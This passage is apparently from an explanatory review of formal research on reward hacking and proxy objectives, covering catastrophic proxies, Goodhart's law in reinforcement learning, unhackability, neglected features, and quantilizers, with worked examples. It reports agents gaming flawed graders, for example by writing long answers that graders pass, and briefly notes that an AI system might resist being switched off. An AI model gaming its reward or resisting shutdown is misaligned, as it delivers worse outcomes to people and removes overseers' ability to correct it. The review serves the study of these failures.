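In a second version, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The true value and the proxy are continuous functions that each reach 0 and 1. The proxy passes the test if, for states sampled from a fixed probability density, it differs from the true value by more than α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every true value function and any such density, some catastrophic proxy passes, however small α and β are. In outline, they start with the true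 value function, lower its highest values slightly, and add a spike that rises to 1 at a state whose true value is 0, making the spike so thin that the samples almost never hit it.

They call this proxy "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. Their theorem shows that catastrophic proxies exist but doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. A distribution that favours simple functions is an obvious candidate, but they point out that the estimate would then depend on the choice of programming language.

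Real errors can follow a pattern rather than look like random spikes. The company's graders overlook false steps in long answers, so a program that searches for answers they will pass can improve its chances by writing long ones.

### How much the designer would have to convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward function a proxy must contain to be safe. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both reward functions are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

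They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The upper baseline is the best expected value of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does neither good nor harm. The lower baseline is the best expected value when a capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no such information. They expect this to be far worse in the cases that concern them, because the agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

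Their main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and independent of what the agent can bring about. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must then contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward function. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability equal to the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation.

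Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. If the agent can bring about only one outcome in a million, the proxy has to rank roughly a million safe outcomes near the top before the agent is likely to be able to bring about one of them.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, a second coin that lands heads 1 per cent of the time, and a p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suppose that one safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them, which gives a prohibitive figure. The bound is that large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among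 all conceivable ones.

The independence assumption matters even more, because under it the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. A target with a short definition, such as "this proof is valid", breaks the assumption and takes few bits to convey. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups with equal rewards. They argue that the required information can remain just as large, but this version still assumes that rewards are independent between groups.

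Marklund and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, a designer with a fixed consequentialist objective can avoid catastrophe only by limiting the agent's capabilities. Another theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, covers an agent that is penalised for departing from the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength beats the upper baseline, however few bits the designer can convey. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether updating the objective during use would avoid catastrophe, and whether a system is safe if its developers train it on such an objective and then stop training.

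### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why this can happen in a Markov decision process.

A policy can be represented by a list of frequencies, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The possible lists form a convex solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so each reward function has one direction in which reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two reward functions disagree. If the angle is 0, they rank all policies in the same order.

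A two-dimensional example shows how increasing the proxy reward can start to lower the true reward. Let the possible policies fill the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (4, −1) and (−1, 1.5). The proxy reward at the point (x, y) is y, and the true reward is x + y, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves straight up, which raises both rewards, until it reaches the edge of the triangle at (0, 1). To increase the proxy reward further, it has to move along the edge to the corner at (−1, 1.5). Along this edge, the proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.5 while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

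In higher dimensions, training can hit many faces, changing direction at each, and any of these changes may cause the true reward to start falling. The risk is lower when the angle between the proxy and true reward functions is small.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who doesn't know the true reward but knows that its angle from the proxy is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction could lower the true reward exactly when φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule stops training before the first such step. The designer can measure cos φ by dividing the proxy reward gained in the step by the gain from a step of the same length in the proxy's own direction. In the triangle, θ is 45 degrees, so sin θ is about 0.71, and cos φ is 1 on the way up and about 0.45 along the edge. The rule therefore stops training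 at (0, 1), just before the true reward falls.

The rule is cautious. If the true reward had been y − x, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, continuing along the same edge would have raised it from 1 to 2.5, and stopping would have given up that gain.

In experiments on small simulated worlds, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ.

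### Proxies that are safe to maximise without limit

A designer might prefer a proxy that needs no stopping rule. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if increasing expected proxy reward can never reduce expected true reward. A proxy is therefore hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

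When the agent may choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random, almost every proxy is hackable. In the triangle, moving from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 0.1) raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, because rewards are linear in the frequencies and a policy inside the solid can move slightly in any direction. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

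When the set of policies is finite, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ever reversing the true order of the policies. For example, if three policies have true values of 1, 2 and 3, a proxy can score the first two equally and the third higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy, neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, exists for finite sets in general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by excluding sets of policies whose frequencies all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward function that isn't constant either rises or falls throughout, so it ranks the policies in the true order or its reverse.

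The same paper extends the idea to agents that have the right reward function but plan with an inaccurate model of the environment. The model is *exploitable* if it reverses the ranking of two policies. On large sets of policies, a model can again avoid this only in the trivial cases. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee an unexploitable model. The paper therefore gives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

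Unhackability is a demanding standard, because a proxy violates it even if the only two policies it ranks in the wrong order are ones no agent would choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a weaker definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward, hacking occurs only if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than a reference policy. In the triangle, maximising the proxy raises the true reward from 0 at the starting policy to 0.5. If the starting policy is the reference, this doesn't count as hacking, even though stopping earlier would have given a true reward of 1.

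*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training the agent to do well under the worst true reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, and reports better worst-case results in five environments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, as the proxy is optimised more strongly, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. In the example of 1,000 options with one false approval, it reverses once, at 31 draws.

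### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also be wrong because it leaves out things that matter. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020. In this model, a state of the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty. Each has a lowest possible value, and raising any of them uses up resources. If the proxy counts only some features, maximising it drives all the others to their lowest values, because the resources they use could instead raise a feature the proxy counts.

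In one of Neth's examples, the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, where neither can be negative and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting point is (2, 2). The best attainable value is about 6.64.

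Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claimed that maximising such a proxy eventually does harm if a technical condition holds. Neth objects that the condition guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough. In the second case, the lower limit on beauty prevents a loss. The condition also excludes any true value function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can fail under such functions too.

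Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It requires that some neglected feature is currently above its lowest value, and that every attainable state where that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than they were. The condition holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition, the dispute is about whether the condition holds in a given case. Neth finds it plausible on the grounds that the world is at least somewhat balanced, so completely neglecting an important feature would do more harm than any gain elsewhere could make up for.

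A proxy that counts every feature can still fail if it trades them off wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that when the attainable combinations are bounded, such a proxy guarantees, at worst, the lowest true value among the efficient combinations. A combination is efficient if no feature can rise without another falling, and the agent may choose the one that people like least.

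### When approximation is harmless

Limiting the search can reduce the harm from errors. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as *quantilizers*, introduced by Jessica Taylor, which choose at random among the highest-scoring options. The safer agent of Everitt and colleagues chose among states in the same way. If one of the 1,000 options is falsely approved, a random choice from the top 10 per cent is worth 0.9405 on average, compared with 0.9495 under a correct proxy. A choice from the top 1 per cent is worth 0.8955 on average instead of 0.9945.

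Choosing at random from the top share q makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is when choosing at random from all options. If the scores are off by c on average over all options, the expected loss from the errors is therefore at most c/q. The program gives up some value for this protection, even when the proxy is correct.

Neth suggests stopping optimisation as soon as things start to get worse. People would only need to notice whether the true value is falling, not measure it. Even that can be hard, because harm may appear late or have other causes. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

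Errors also do no harm if the agent cannot reach them. If option 0 is unavailable, the maximiser takes option 999. Similarly, the false reward a robot would receive in the shower does no harm if the robot cannot enter it. But a more capable agent may be able to reach more cases, so an error that is harmless today may become harmful.

Restricting the class of possible goals can also help. If every proxy score is within ε of the true value, maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value, because the chosen option's score is at most ε too high and the best option's score is at most ε too low. Testing random samples does not ensure that every score is this accurate, because it can miss a thin spike. Limiting how steeply values can change rules out such spikes.

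Suppose the states are the points from 0 to 1, and both the true value and the proxy change by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the two differ by more than 0.01 on less than 1 per cent of the line, every point is within 0.01 of one where they differ by at most 0.01. They can therefore differ by at most 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05 anywhere, and maximising the proxy gives a true value at most 0.1 below the best possible. This bound weakens quickly in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, a cube that fills 1 per cent of the space has sides 0.63 long, which is wide enough for the proxy to rise far above the true value inside it.

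To be harmless, a small error in the rewards must also be small compared with the differences in value between policies. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with three states. From a common state with reward 0, the agent can reach an intermediate state with reward −1 and then a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. An agent that repeats this cycle earns 99 points every 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 per step.

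Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because people value being there as a means of reaching the goal. Staying there then earns 5 per step under the proxy, while going round earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. The 6-point error is small relative to a reward of 100, but it is more than three times the difference between the best and worst policies, which is less than 2 points per step.
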